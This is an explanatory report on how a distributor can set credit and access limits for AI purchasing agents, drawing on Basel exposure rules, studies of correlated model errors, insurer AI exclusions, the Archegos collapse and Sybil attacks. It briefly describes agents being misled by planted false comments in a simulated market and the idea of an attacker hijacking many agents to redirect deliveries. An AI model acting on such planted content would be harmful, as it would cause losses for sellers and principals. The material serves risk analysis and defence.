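Some permissions have no maximum loss. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems that let AI models trade options. Thirteen could make trades with unlimited potential losses, such as selling someone the right to buy shares at a fixed price without owning the shares. The seller's loss grows as the share price rises. Seventeen of the 26 systems could trade without a mandatory human step. Customer approval did not cap losses, since two brokers' products required the customer to approve every order but still allowed trades with unlimited potential losses. Another product, Webull's, had order-size controls in its code, but the functions that check option orders never used them. No limit can accommodate an infinite *A*, so the organization has to remove the permission or replace it with one whose worst case is finite, such as permission to buy options with money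 already in the account.

Here is the measure applied to the purchasing agent of a restaurant chain that the distributor knows well. All of the figures are invented.

| Part of the exposure | What it consists of | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered but unpaid (*G*) | Ovens and refrigerators on 30-day credit | $450,000 |
| Prepayments (*P*) | A deposit for used equipment the chain is selling back | $50,000 |
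| Commitments (*C*) | Custom ovens ordered from a factory for this buyer | $200,000 |
| Access (*A*) | 10,000 other customers' records, at $20 each | $200,000 |
| Access (*A*) | Stock records the agent can alter, at two days' lost sales | $60,000 |
| Total (*E*) | | $960,000 |

An accounts department that looked only at invoices would see less than half of this exposure. The table also shows that access and credit count toward the same allowance. The agent hardly needs to read other customers' records to buy ovens, and if the distributor removed that access, it could extend $200,000 more credit without increasing the total.

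### From a loss budget to a limit

Whether $960,000 is too much depends on the distributor's loss budget, the largest loss from a single failure that it has decided it can bear. Call this *B*, and let *s* be the share of the exposure that it would lose if the counterparty failed. The limit is then

*L* = *B* / *s*.

Suppose the distributor has $4 million of capital and adopts Basel's percentages. Its loss budget is 25% of that, or $1 million per counterparty. It reports exposures of $400,000 or more to its owners, who take the place of a bank's supervisor. If a failure would cost it the whole exposure, *s* is 1 and the exposure limit is also $1 million. Its exposure to the restaurant chain is already well past the reporting threshold and only $40,000 below the limit.

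Now suppose the distributor expects to recover half the value of its goods from a buyer that fails to pay. For an exposure made up only of goods, *s* is 0.5 and the limit doubles to $2 million. For the restaurant chain, the discount applies only to the $450,000 of delivered goods, because the distributor cannot repossess leaked data or a deposit already spent. If the chain failed, the distributor would lose $735,000, so it could deliver another $530,000 of ovens before reaching its limit.

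Dividing by *s* departs from the Basel framework, which in effect always sets *s* to 1. The Basel Committee excluded expected bankruptcy recoveries from the measure because the limit concerns the maximum possible loss. But it suggested that physical collateral might deserve consideration for smaller banks outside its framework, so there is some basis for applying the discount to a seller of ovens.

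With an untrusted agent, though, how much the distributor recovers depends on why the buyer failed to pay. If the agent ordered too many ovens by mistake, they are probably in the buyer's warehouse and the distributor can collect nearly all of them, but if the buyer was a fraud, the ovens are gone. A distributor that recovers half on average could still lose the entire $2 million, half its capital, to a fraud. It should therefore set *s* below 1 only for what it could recover even in the worst of these cases, and should set *s* to 1 for unpaid goods held by a stranger.

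Capital can also overstate how much a company can lose. The distributor's $4 million may consist largely of a warehouse and unsold stock, which it can't quickly turn into cash to pay wages. If it has $300,000 in the bank and no way to borrow, failing to collect a $1 million bill could close it even though its accounts would still show $3 million of capital. Such a company should base its loss budget on the cash it could raise in time to pay its own bills, if that is less than its capital.

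### Is 25% the right number?

The arithmetic doesn't require a limit of exactly 25%. CEBS called the threshold "in some ways arbitrary" and compared it to the 8% minimum ratio in the capital rules, which also roughly reflects how much risk supervisors will tolerate. Before the Basel standard, limits in the committee's member countries ranged from 10% to 50% of capital. For the distributor, that range would be $400,000 to $2 million.

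The history of bank failures doesn't show how large the limit should be either. Critics told CEBS that there were few compelling examples of banks brought down by a single large exposure. CEBS replied that this was to be expected because most countries already had limits. It also noted that a number of Norwegian banks had taken on exposures above 25% of their capital, which suggests that some institutions will lend too much to one borrower if they can. This is a reasonable case for having a limit, but it doesn't show that 25% is better than 15% or 35%.

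The distributor still gains from fixing a number before a tempting order arrives, and it can check its accounts to see whether it could lose that sum and still pay its staff and suppliers. For untrusted agents, 25% looks like the top of the sensible range, because four failures at the limit would use up the distributor's capital, and agents that run on the same model may well fail together. Basel's limit falls to 15% where one failure is likely to spread, which would give the distributor a loss budget of $600,000.

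### Losses without a price

The $20 per record in the table is the weakest figure in the example, because a leaked delivery address might cost nothing or might lead to a lawsuit. Hua and colleagues designed their standard to put financial guarantees behind agents' work, but they limited it to monetary assets because other losses depend so heavily on context.

An uncertain price for data is more useful than leaving the data out of the exposure, which amounts to pricing it at zero. The distributor can also make the estimate matter less by capping the number of records an agent can read. An error of $50 per record changes the exposure by $500,000 if the agent can read all 10,000 records, but by only $5,000 if it can read just the 100 that concern its own principal's orders. Chen's system has a separate budget for reading, and a seller could similarly set a hard limit on records as well as dollars.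 If nobody can name a plausible worst case, as with medical histories or the credentials to a payment system, the distributor should treat the loss as unlimited and refuse access.

### Firms with only a few customers

A bank with thousands of borrowers can refuse to lend more to one of them when the loan reaches 25% of the bank's capital, but a small manufacturer that sells half its output to a single chain might have to close if it applied a similar limit. Small banks have a related problem because they often have few other banks to deal with, and regulators have made a concession for them. CEBS proposed limiting exposures between banks to 25% of capital or a fixed sum, whichever was greater. The EU rule quoted by the EBA, the EU's banking authority, sets that sum at €150 million, and the UK sets it at £130 million. A British bank with £200 million of Tier 1 capital may therefore have an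 exposure of up to £130 million to another bank, or 65% of its capital. Under the PRA's rules, an exposure that relies on the fixed sum may not exceed 100% of capital unless the regulator agrees.

That concession gives small firms little reason to raise their limits for untrusted agents, because it covers only exposures to other banks and investment firms, which have their own supervisors. The limit for ordinary borrowers remains 25%.

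A small firm can often keep the customer by asking for payment sooner. Take a manufacturer with $100,000 of capital, a loss budget of $25,000 and a customer whose agent orders $10,000 of parts every week. On 30-day credit, the customer would owe $50,000 by the fifth shipment, twice the loss budget. If invoices were due after 14 days and the manufacturer held new shipments until every invoice then due was paid, the customer would never owe more than $20,000 and could buy just as much over the year. Some customers will refuse those terms. The manufacturer may still decide that the sales are worth the risk, but it should know that one default could cost it half its capital.

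## Which agents should count as one counterparty?

A limit per counterparty protects the distributor only if its counterparties don't all fail at once. Suppose it now has 200 customers that order through agents. Each is a separate firm and owes $20,000, which is 0.5% of the distributor's $4 million in capital and far below the 25% limit. Together they owe $4 million, an amount equal to all of the distributor's capital.

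Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing in any month, and each failure costs the distributor the whole $20,000. On average, two agents fail each month and the distributor loses $40,000. If the failures are independent, eight or fewer agents fail in more than 999 months out of 1,000, so the monthly loss almost never exceeds $160,000, or 4% of capital.

Now suppose that 120 of the agents run on the same model, and that a flaw in it makes all of them fail together, again with a probability of 1% per month. The average monthly loss is still $40,000, but in one month out of a hundred the distributor loses $2.4 million on those agents, or 60% of its capital. The chance of this happening within a year is about 11%. The distributor could not predict it from past losses, because until that month only the other 80 agents fail. It loses about $16,000 a month on them, which makes its customers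 look safer than they are.

### Basel's two tests

Banks must apply the 25% limit to the combined debt of "connected counterparties", meaning borrowers so closely linked that if one failed, the others very likely would too. The Basel Committee sets two tests, and borrowers that meet either one count as connected.

The control test is whether one borrower controls another. A bank must assume control if one borrower owns more than half of the other's voting rights. It must also look for less formal control, such as a voting agreement among shareholders, the power to appoint most of a board, or a contract that gives one company a say over another's key decisions. *Challenges in supervising banks' large exposures* (Pozdyshev, Svoronos and van Zyl, 2023) explains that a parent company in trouble is likely to take money out of the companies it controls.

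Under the test of economic interdependence, a bank treats two borrowers as one counterparty if one's financial trouble would probably spread to the other, even if neither owns the other. Banks must consider at least seven signs of this. For example, a landlord may get half its income from one tenant, or a manufacturer may sell much of its output to a customer it could not easily replace. Two borrowers may also expect to repay their loans from the same source of income, or depend on the same lender with no alternative. The bank can still treat them separately if it shows its supervisor that the weaker one could find other customers or funding in time.

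Such investigations take work, so the committee requires banks to look for economic links only when a single borrower owes more than 5% of Tier 1 capital. The distributor's equivalent threshold would be $200,000, ten times what any of the 200 agents owes, so that rule would never require it to check what they have in common. It should instead investigate any link that might connect agents who together owe more than $200,000, however small their individual debts are.

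Banks and their supervisors find the tests hard to apply. The criteria leave room for interpretation. Pozdyshev and his co-authors interviewed ten supervisory authorities, and some described cases where one bank grouped certain borrowers together and other banks did not. The EU has expanded the seven signs to eleven and added worked scenarios. Supervisors can rarely check all of a large bank's groupings, so they also depend on what banks tell them, and banks may understate or hide links, deliberately or not.

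Under Basel, a bank that wants to treat apparently linked borrowers as separate has to justify it. The distributor could likewise ask buyers that appear linked to show why they should be counted separately, though it can check even less than a bank supervisor can.

### What can link two agents

The control test carries over to agents fairly easily. Agents that act for the same principal are one counterparty, because that principal owes all their debts. Principals under common ownership also count as one, as they would at a bank. (A principal can evade this test by hiding behind many false identities.) A company that runs purchasing agents for hundreds of small firms is a harder case. It doesn't own its clients or owe their debts, but it can change how all their agents behave with one update. This resembles the controlling influence by contract that Basel tells banks to look for.

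Basel's economic interdependence criterion needs more adaptation to fit agents. Most of the signs Basel lists describe trouble that passes from one borrower to another, but the 120 agents in the example fail together because they share a flaw, even if they have no dealings with each other.

Basel's rules on investment funds are a closer precedent. If a bank invests in several funds with the same manager, it must treat them as connected when the manager is a source of risk, even if the funds hold different assets. It need not connect them if, for example, the law separates the funds' assets from the manager. When several outside parties could each cause an investment to fail, the bank counts the full investment toward its exposure to each of them.

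The distributor could keep its totals in the same way. An agent that owes $20,000, runs on model M and pays through wallet W would add $20,000 to the total for M and another $20,000 to the total for W. The totals would then sum to more than $4 million, but this is harmless because each total measures the loss from a different failure. Separate totals also keep the groups from merging. If agent A shares a model with agent B, and B shares a wallet with agent C, there may be no single failure that would affect both A and C.

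Agents can share any of their parts. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model that plans, a harness that turns the model's outputs into actions, and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory. Agents also rely on outside services for data, payments and identity.

| Shared link | How agents could fail together | What the distributor can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | One firm stops paying for all its agents | Often visible from company registers, delivery addresses and payment accounts |
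| Base model | All misread the same instruction in the same way | Usually only what the agent declares |
| Agent software | A faulty update repeats every order | Sometimes, because software often identifies itself when it connects, though its user can change the label |
| Tool or data source | One false price or report reaches every agent | Rarely, except for the distributor's own website and catalog |
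| Payment provider | An outage stops every payment | Yes, from incoming payments |
| Identity provider | A thief with its signing key issues false credentials | Yes, from the credentials |

The distributor can easily see that 150 of its customers pay through one wallet, but if that wallet stopped working, most of them could pay by bank transfer within days, much like a borrower who can find other funding in time. A flaw in a shared model is more dangerous because agents could place thousands of wrong orders before anyone switched them to another model. It is also much harder to see from outside that agents share a model. Even the principal may be wrong about which model it is using, as the audit of resellers showed.

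The distributor controls one of the data sources the agents share, its catalog. If the catalog lists the price of a crate where an agent expects the price of a single pan, all 200 agents could make the same mistake on the same afternoon. Correcting the page would cost the distributor less than any exposure limit.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The available evidence suggests that selling to agents that run on many different models would protect the distributor less than it would if the models' mistakes were unrelated.

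The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the study measures agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the distributor still has to worry about errors that tempt every model.

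Having the same maker explains only part of this. On Hugging Face, pairs of models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same architecture about 8 points more often. On Helm, the effect of a shared company was only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. According to the researchers' regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of their shared errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two, so an outsider would have put them in separate groups.

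Newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

The effect of mixing models can be put in numbers. If two agents each fail with probability *p*, and their failures have correlation *ρ* (0 if unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then

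P(both fail) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

This is a simplified form of an equation in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The study paired up 15 open-weight models and measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With *p* at 1%, two independent agents would both fail once in 10,000 months. They would both fail about 27 times in that period with a correlation of 0.26, and about 37 times with 0.36. Mixing families would therefore prevent roughly a quarter of the double failures, but they would still be far more common than with independent agents. These figures are only illustrations, because a correlation measured on false claims may not hold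 for unpaid invoices.

In the experiment itself, mixing families helped even less. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The models made so many errors that much of the overlap was coincidence, which a lower correlation does not reduce.

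This also matters if the distributor uses a language model to screen incoming orders, because that model may accept the same mistake that the buyer's agent made. A panel of models is not much safer. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

### When agents read the same false report

Agents can also fail together because they were given the same information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this in a simulated market for a single asset. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with traders run by language models. At first, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the number of language-model traders grew.

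The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. The comments misled the agents, which often traded in the wrong direction. When language models made up the whole market, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The agents' similar behavior had been an advantage as long as the information they shared was accurate. An attack that works on one agent often works on others too.

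In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each model's behavior that the gap between price and value did not explain. Averaging over any number of such models could reduce the variance of this unexplained part only from 0.021 to 0.010, about the same reduction as averaging two fully independent models. Pairs from the same provider were not significantly more alike than other pairs. This is weak evidence, because seven models make only 21 pairs, and Kim and colleagues found a provider effect with far more data. Both studies found that more capable models resemble each other more, which suggests that the problem may grow.

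Central banks are studying the same question. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones run by language models, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The partners also plan to examine how such behavior amplifies stress and what interventions might change it, according to the project's poster. Breeden said the aim was to learn which features of an agent's design could cause herding. In June 2026 the project was still under way and BIS had announced no results.

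None of these experiments involved agents that buy goods on credit, so the distributor cannot use them to estimate how likely its 120 agents are to fail in the same month. But they do give it good reason not to treat two agents as independent merely because they run on models with different names. Simultaneous failures have already happened with ordinary software, most famously in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many organizations at once.

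### How insurers treat losses that arrive together

Insurers face a larger version of the distributor's problem, because thousands of their clients may depend on the same few models. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* summarizes a November 2025 Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

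*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes his remark and gives the fullest account of what followed. An insurer can normally cover a thousand firms because only a few will have a fire or a lawsuit in the same year. If all thousand run on one faulty model, the insurer in effect has one very large client. A standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

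Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that in September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which could leave claims open to dispute. Two months later, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general liability and professional liability policies.

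Insurers that exclude AI altogether in effect set a limit of zero, like the banks' rule on transfers by outside agents. Other insurers use sub-limits, which cover AI losses only up to a small part of the policy's total. Losses can still add up when one fault affects many policies. If an insurer had 1,000 policies with a $1 million sub-limit on each, for example, one faulty model could cost it $1 billion. A few specialists offer explicit AI coverage, but only up to $25–50 million per client. Losses from nuclear accidents and terrorism can also be too large and too closely linked for private insurers, so governments agreed to bear part of the cost. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare something similar for AI.

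The exclusions show that insurers cannot price this risk, but they don't show that joint failures are common. Insurers were also reacting to a rapid rise in AI lawsuits and a lack of data on past losses. According to CSIS, the most basic problem is that insurers cannot see which models their clients run or how they use them, so even a large insurer lacks the same information as the distributor. Knowing the provider may not be enough to tell whether clients' risks are independent. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, which warns that losses can spread even among clients with different AI providers.

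The distributor should therefore not assume that insurance would cover its $2.4 million loss. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which might include a loss caused by a customer's agent. The chief executive of Marsh, another large broker, has warned that exclusions this broad could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

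### Would grouping by model stop most trade?

One objection to counting all agents on one model as a single counterparty is that only a few companies make the leading models. If the distributor applied its $1 million limit to each model, it would have to cut the combined credit of the 120 agents from $2.4 million to $1 million, or about $8,300 each. Those customers have done nothing wrong, and each might be able to repay the full $20,000.

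In practice the cut could be deeper, because the distributor usually doesn't know which model an agent runs on. If it followed Basel's rule for unknown borrowers, all 200 agents would fall into one group and get $5,000 each, enough for a single weekly order. The research on shared errors also supports grouping agents that run on different models, since they may fail together too, and taken to its extreme, this reasoning would put every agent in one group.

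The objection is strong, but it applies only to credit. A buyer that pays before shipment adds nothing to the unpaid total, so the distributor can keep selling to an agent whose group has reached its limit. The example also assumes that each failure causes a total loss. As with a single buyer, the distributor could recover most of the goods if a model flaw had made the agents order too many ovens. It would lose everything only if, say, an attacker had hijacked all 120 agents and redirected the deliveries.

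A looser limit per model would account for this. The earlier formula, *L* = *B* / *s*, works for a group if *s* is the share of the group's total debt that the distributor would lose in the worst plausible shared failure. With a loss budget of $1 million and *s* at one half, the limit per model becomes $2 million, and the 120 agents could owe about $16,700 each. However, nobody has good data on *s*. If it were actually 1, such a failure could lose the distributor the full $2 million, which is half its capital.

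US banking law contains a two-tier limit of this kind. A bank's dealings with any one affiliate may not exceed 10% of the bank's capital, and its dealings with all affiliates together may not exceed 20%, as Pozdyshev and colleagues note. Because the first limit is low, the second can be looser and still hold the combined total to an amount the bank could survive losing. Each of the distributor's customers already owes only 0.5% of the distributor's capital, so the distributor could set its limit per model many times higher than that and still stay within 25%.

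Another option is to replace the limit per model with a stress test, which calculates what the organization would lose in an imagined disaster. The distributor might first suppose that the most common model fails and half the goods are gone, at a cost of $1.2 million. It might then suppose that a wallet used by 150 of its customers stops working for two weeks. It would eventually collect the $3 million they owe, but with only $300,000 in the bank, it might be unable to pay its staff in the meantime. A limit designed to cap losses would not have covered that second danger. Breeden made a related case to central banks, urging authorities to assume a higher likelihood of disruption at several firms at once and to improve their stress tests of it. However, a stress test doesn't block any orders, and one run in January is of little use for judging debts that agents run up in March.

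The distributor could also limit its total exposure to agents. The limit would work without any knowledge of their models, software or data sources, even if agents on different models failed together. But the distributor would have to recognize agents, and buyers would have a reason to conceal that they were using one. Honest customers would also share the limit, so an agent that placed forty orders on Monday morning could use all of it.

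| Approach | What the distributor must know | Credit available to the 200 agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million limit per model | Each agent's model | $2.6 million, if no other model reaches the limit | Falls to $1 million if the models are unknown |
| $2 million limit per model | Each agent's model, and the share lost if it fails | $3.6 million | An optimistic guess could cost half the capital |
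| Stress test alone | Which shared failures are plausible, and their cost | $4 million, unless the distributor acts on the result | Blocks nothing |
| $2 million limit on all agents | Which buyers are agents | $2 million | Undeclared agents escape it, and honest buyers compete for room |

For a seller that deals with strangers' agents, the limit on all agents combined seems best because it depends least on facts the seller cannot check. A stress test is a sensible way to set its size. If the worst plausible disaster would cost the distributor half of what all agents owe, a $2 million limit keeps the loss within its $1 million budget. The distributor still needs a limit for each principal within that total, to contain ordinary defaults and prevent one customer from using the whole allowance.

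Limits per model make more sense on a marketplace whose operator hosts the agents and therefore knows which models they run on. The operator could tell each seller how much of its credit depends on one model without revealing which customers use that model.

A combined limit on all agents will become more restrictive as more customers use them. If nearly every order came from an agent, a $2 million limit on agents would in effect be a $2 million limit on all the distributor's credit sales. The distributor would then have to ask more customers to pay in advance, or find out enough about their agents to justify treating some agents separately.

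## How are limits evaded, and what makes evasion harder?

The distributor's limits work only if it can tell when two orders come from the same buyer and knows roughly what that buyer owes elsewhere. A buyer who wants more credit than the limit allows can split one large deal into small ones, pose as several parties, or borrow from many lenders who don't share information. Such buyers hide the links on purpose, whereas agents that share a model can fail together without anyone intending to deceive.

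### Splitting a large dealing into small ones

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone with $27,000 in cash might therefore deposit $9,000 on each of three days. Federal law makes this a crime, called structuring, if the purpose is to avoid the report, even when the depositor earned the money honestly. Banks must also add up a customer's cash deposits over each business day and report the total if they know it exceeds $10,000. That rule doesn't catch deposits spread over several days, so the criminal law has to deter those.

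The threat of prosecution works because the bank knows who its customer is. The distributor can't threaten an anonymous agent, so it has to rely on totals. Its credit rule adds each order to everything the buyer owes, so ten orders of $1,500 use up the limit just as one order of $15,000 would. Splitting an order does work against a rule that applies to each order separately, such as a requirement that an employee approve any order above $5,000. It also works against a total that resets on a fixed date. If each buyer could order $15,000 of goods per calendar month, an agent could order $15,000 of goods just before midnight on January 31 and another $15,000 just after.

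A rolling window closes this gap. At each order, the distributor's software adds up what the buyer has taken over the previous 30 days, so the two midnight orders count toward the same limit. The rule mainly burdens honest customers with uneven needs, such as a restaurant chain that opens three branches in one month.

A limit per time window only slows down an agent that is willing to wait. An agent that may read 100 customer records a day can copy all 10,000 in 100 days. Unpaid goods stop counting toward exposure when the buyer pays for them, but nobody can take back a leaked record, so access to data also needs a lifetime cap.

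### How Archegos borrowed from a dozen banks

Archegos Capital Management was a New York firm that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. When it collapsed in March 2021, its banks and brokers lost about $10 billion, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023). Credit Suisse alone lost $5.5 billion.

Archegos made most of its bets through total return swaps, contracts in which a bank pays its client any rise in a share's price and the client pays the bank any fall. The bank usually buys the shares, so its gains on them cover what it owes the client. The client deposits collateral, called initial margin, which the bank keeps if the client cannot pay. Because the banks owned the shares, Archegos did not appear among the companies' large shareholders. As a family office, it also didn't have to report its holdings and debts to regulators the way other large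 hedge funds did, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Four Charged In Connection With Multi-Billion Dollar Collapse Of Archegos Capital Management* (2022).

The SEC's *Complaint* (2022), a civil suit by the US markets regulator, gives the fullest account of the deception. Archegos had swaps with about a dozen banks and brokers. Each limited how large a position it would finance, but could see little or nothing of Archegos's positions elsewhere. As Archegos reached these limits, it pressed its existing banks for higher limits and looked for new banks. By late March 2021 it had exposure to more than half the shares of the media company ViacomCBS and over 70% of the shares of GSX, a Chinese education company. Its positions totaled more than $160 billion, on capital of about $36 billion.

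When banks asked how concentrated the portfolio was, Archegos's risk chief repeatedly told them the largest position was about 35% of capital. The SEC alleged the chief financial officer had told him to use that number whether or not it was true. One bank heard 30% when the actual figure was 98%.

In February 2021, an employee at another bank noticed that the biggest disclosed holders of GSX were banks, as one would expect if they had bought the shares to cover swaps with Archegos. When the employee raised this with Archegos, its head trader replied that other investors must account for the banks' holdings. The bank accepted this and let Archegos add to its position, although Archegos already had exposure to about 59% of the company.

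The risk chief and the head trader pleaded guilty. In July 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of charges that included securities fraud, wire fraud and market manipulation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York counted at least nine defrauded banks in *Founder And Head Of Archegos Capital Management Bill Hwang Sentenced*. The judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison and ordered him to pay over $9 billion in restitution.

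### Why Credit Suisse did not enforce its own limits

Archegos's lies only partly explain Credit Suisse's loss. A law firm hired by a special committee of the bank's board found that the bank's staff had all the information they needed to see the danger (Credit Suisse, *Report on Archegos Capital Management*, 2021).

Until 2019 Archegos deposited margin averaging 20% of the value of its swaps, and the swaps never breached Credit Suisse's limit on potential exposure. Archegos then said that another broker charged less, and Credit Suisse cut its standard margin rate to 7.5%. The margin was also fixed in dollars for the life of each swap, typically two years. A swap on $100 million of shares, for example, would require $7.5 million of margin. If the shares doubled in value, Archegos could withdraw its $100 million gain, but the margin would stay at $7.5 million, less than 4% of the position.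 If the shares then fell by 10% and Archegos could not pay the $20 million it owed, the bank would be $12.5 million short. By September 2020 the average margin on Archegos's swaps had fallen to 5.9%, partly because margins were fixed in dollars and partly because the bank had accepted even lower rates on some trades.

Potential exposure was the bank's estimate of the most it could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of cases. The limit was $20 million, but the estimate reached $203 million in April 2020 and $528 million, or 26 times the limit, on August 24. For 169 days, the bank's records listed the breach as needing correction.

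Nobody acted decisively, partly because the bank had changed its method of calculation in January 2020 and staff distrusted the new numbers after finding errors in them. That excuse was weak, because a separate measure, the simulated loss in a severe stock market crash, had reached $828 million in July against a limit of $250 million. Managers responded by measuring Archegos against a milder scenario, called "Bad Week", but the simulated loss still exceeded the limit.

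The limits also did not stop any trades. Traders were supposed to get approval for a trade that would breach the potential exposure limit, but they never checked it before dealing and left such matters to a risk unit inside the business. The head of that unit was a former sales manager whose clients had included Archegos. (Whether staff should be able to override a warning at all is a question for later.)

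Above all, the business feared losing Archegos as a client. Its contract allowed it to demand more margin on three days' notice, but it regarded doing so as a "nuclear" option. In February 2021, when a credit manager suggested asking for $1 billion, the head of the risk unit objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank had earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, and it eventually lost more than 300 times that amount.

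Credit Suisse raised its limits on Archegos instead of enforcing them. In October 2020 managers temporarily allowed Archegos a stress loss of $900 million at one of the bank's British units. The Prudential Regulation Authority noted that this was only $100 million below the unit's limit for top-rated clearing houses and key governments. Early in 2021 the bank downgraded Archegos's credit rating but raised its potential exposure limit to $50 million, five times the guideline for the new rating. Archegos's estimated potential exposure was $46 million when staff prepared the review, so the new limit would have ended the breach without reducing the exposure. But the estimate had passed $300 million before the change received final approval.

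Strictly enforcing that limit would not have been enough either. In February Archegos agreed to add $500 million of margin, mostly by reclassifying money it already had at the bank. On March 5 the model estimated potential exposure at about $220,000, well within the limit. Three weeks later the bank began taking losses that reached $5.5 billion. Even a strictly enforced limit can allow a ruinous position if the model estimating the exposure is bad. This is a good argument for the distributor's cruder method of counting everything the buyer owes.

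### The last three weeks

On March 8 a committee of senior managers decided to move Archegos to margin that adjusted as its positions changed, or else ask for $250 million more. The bank's engineers had calculated in February that its usual rules for adjustable margin would require another $3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that the head of the risk unit had shared this figure with the credit department. Archegos kept postponing calls about the change, and between March 11 and 19 it withdrew $2.4 billion of past gains it had left at the bank.

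ViacomCBS announced on March 22 that it would sell new shares, and its share price fell. Archegos bought more to prop up its holdings, which used up its cash. On the afternoon of March 24, its risk chief persuaded another bank to release $248 million by claiming that Archegos had $9 billion in cash, when it had almost none, according to the SEC. That evening Archegos told Credit Suisse that it could not meet the next day's demands.

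Margin calls from all of Archegos's swap counterparties exceeded $13 billion that week, according to the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator. On March 25 Archegos asked its brokers to wait while it sold its positions slowly. They refused, and Credit Suisse declared a default the next morning. The bank then had to sell a huge portfolio while other banks were selling the same shares.

| Fact about Archegos | Did Credit Suisse know? |
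|---|---|
| It was far over its limits | Yes, from the bank's own reports |
| Its margin was too low | Yes, and the bank could have demanded more |
| It held similar positions at other banks | Yes, because Archegos had said so |
| How large those positions were | No, Archegos refused to answer specific questions |
| How much of its capital was in one stock | Probably not; an unnamed bank in the SEC's complaint, with matching contract terms, heard the 35% figure |

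The concealment helps explain how Archegos grew so large across a dozen banks, but Credit Suisse could have protected itself using only the facts in the first two rows. If Archegos had paid the extra $3 billion, that would have covered more than half the bank's loss. If it had taken its business elsewhere, the bank would have had little left to lose. Credit Suisse moved 195 clients to adjustable margin in the 90 days after the default, compared with four in the six months before.

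### What regulators changed and what they dropped

The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Credit Suisse's British units £87 million. In December 2024 the Basel Committee issued guidelines that call on banks to investigate such clients more thoroughly, before taking them on and as they trade, and to set margin according to risk. These guidelines would have supported the junior staff at Credit Suisse who raised concerns, but a bank that follows the guidelines still depends largely on what the client chooses to disclose.

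In December 2021 the SEC went further and proposed that anyone with a very large position in swaps on a company's securities report it publicly. The rule would have made Archegos's GSX position public under its own name. Investment firms objected that rivals could use the reports to work out their strategies, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025. It had already dropped a plan to treat some holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares, which would have brought more positions under the existing disclosure rules.

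Rules that predate the collapse have required dealers since November 2021 to report individual swaps on shares to central databases. US regulators can therefore see more than they could in 2020, but a bank still can't look up how much its client has borrowed from other banks.

### One principal with a hundred names

Archegos dealt with every bank under its own name, but a dishonest user of AI agents could approach a single seller under many names. This is called a Sybil attack. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), where he argued that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot rule out such attacks under realistic conditions.

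The social network Moltbook had 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 known people behind them. If a seller offered each agent $15,000 of credit, the average person there could borrow about $1.3 million. Moltbook's agents were not customers of such a seller, but the example shows how little a limit per agent restricts a person who runs many agents.

The economics of the attack are simple. Let *g* be what a dishonest principal can gain from one identity before the limit stops it, *c* the cost of creating that identity, and *d* any deposit it forfeits when it defaults. With *n* identities, the principal's profit is

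*n*(*g* − *c* − *d*).

If *g* is larger than *c* + *d*, every extra identity adds to the profit, and a lower limit only means that the principal needs more names. A limit per identity therefore deters the attack only if

*g* ≤ *c* + *d*.

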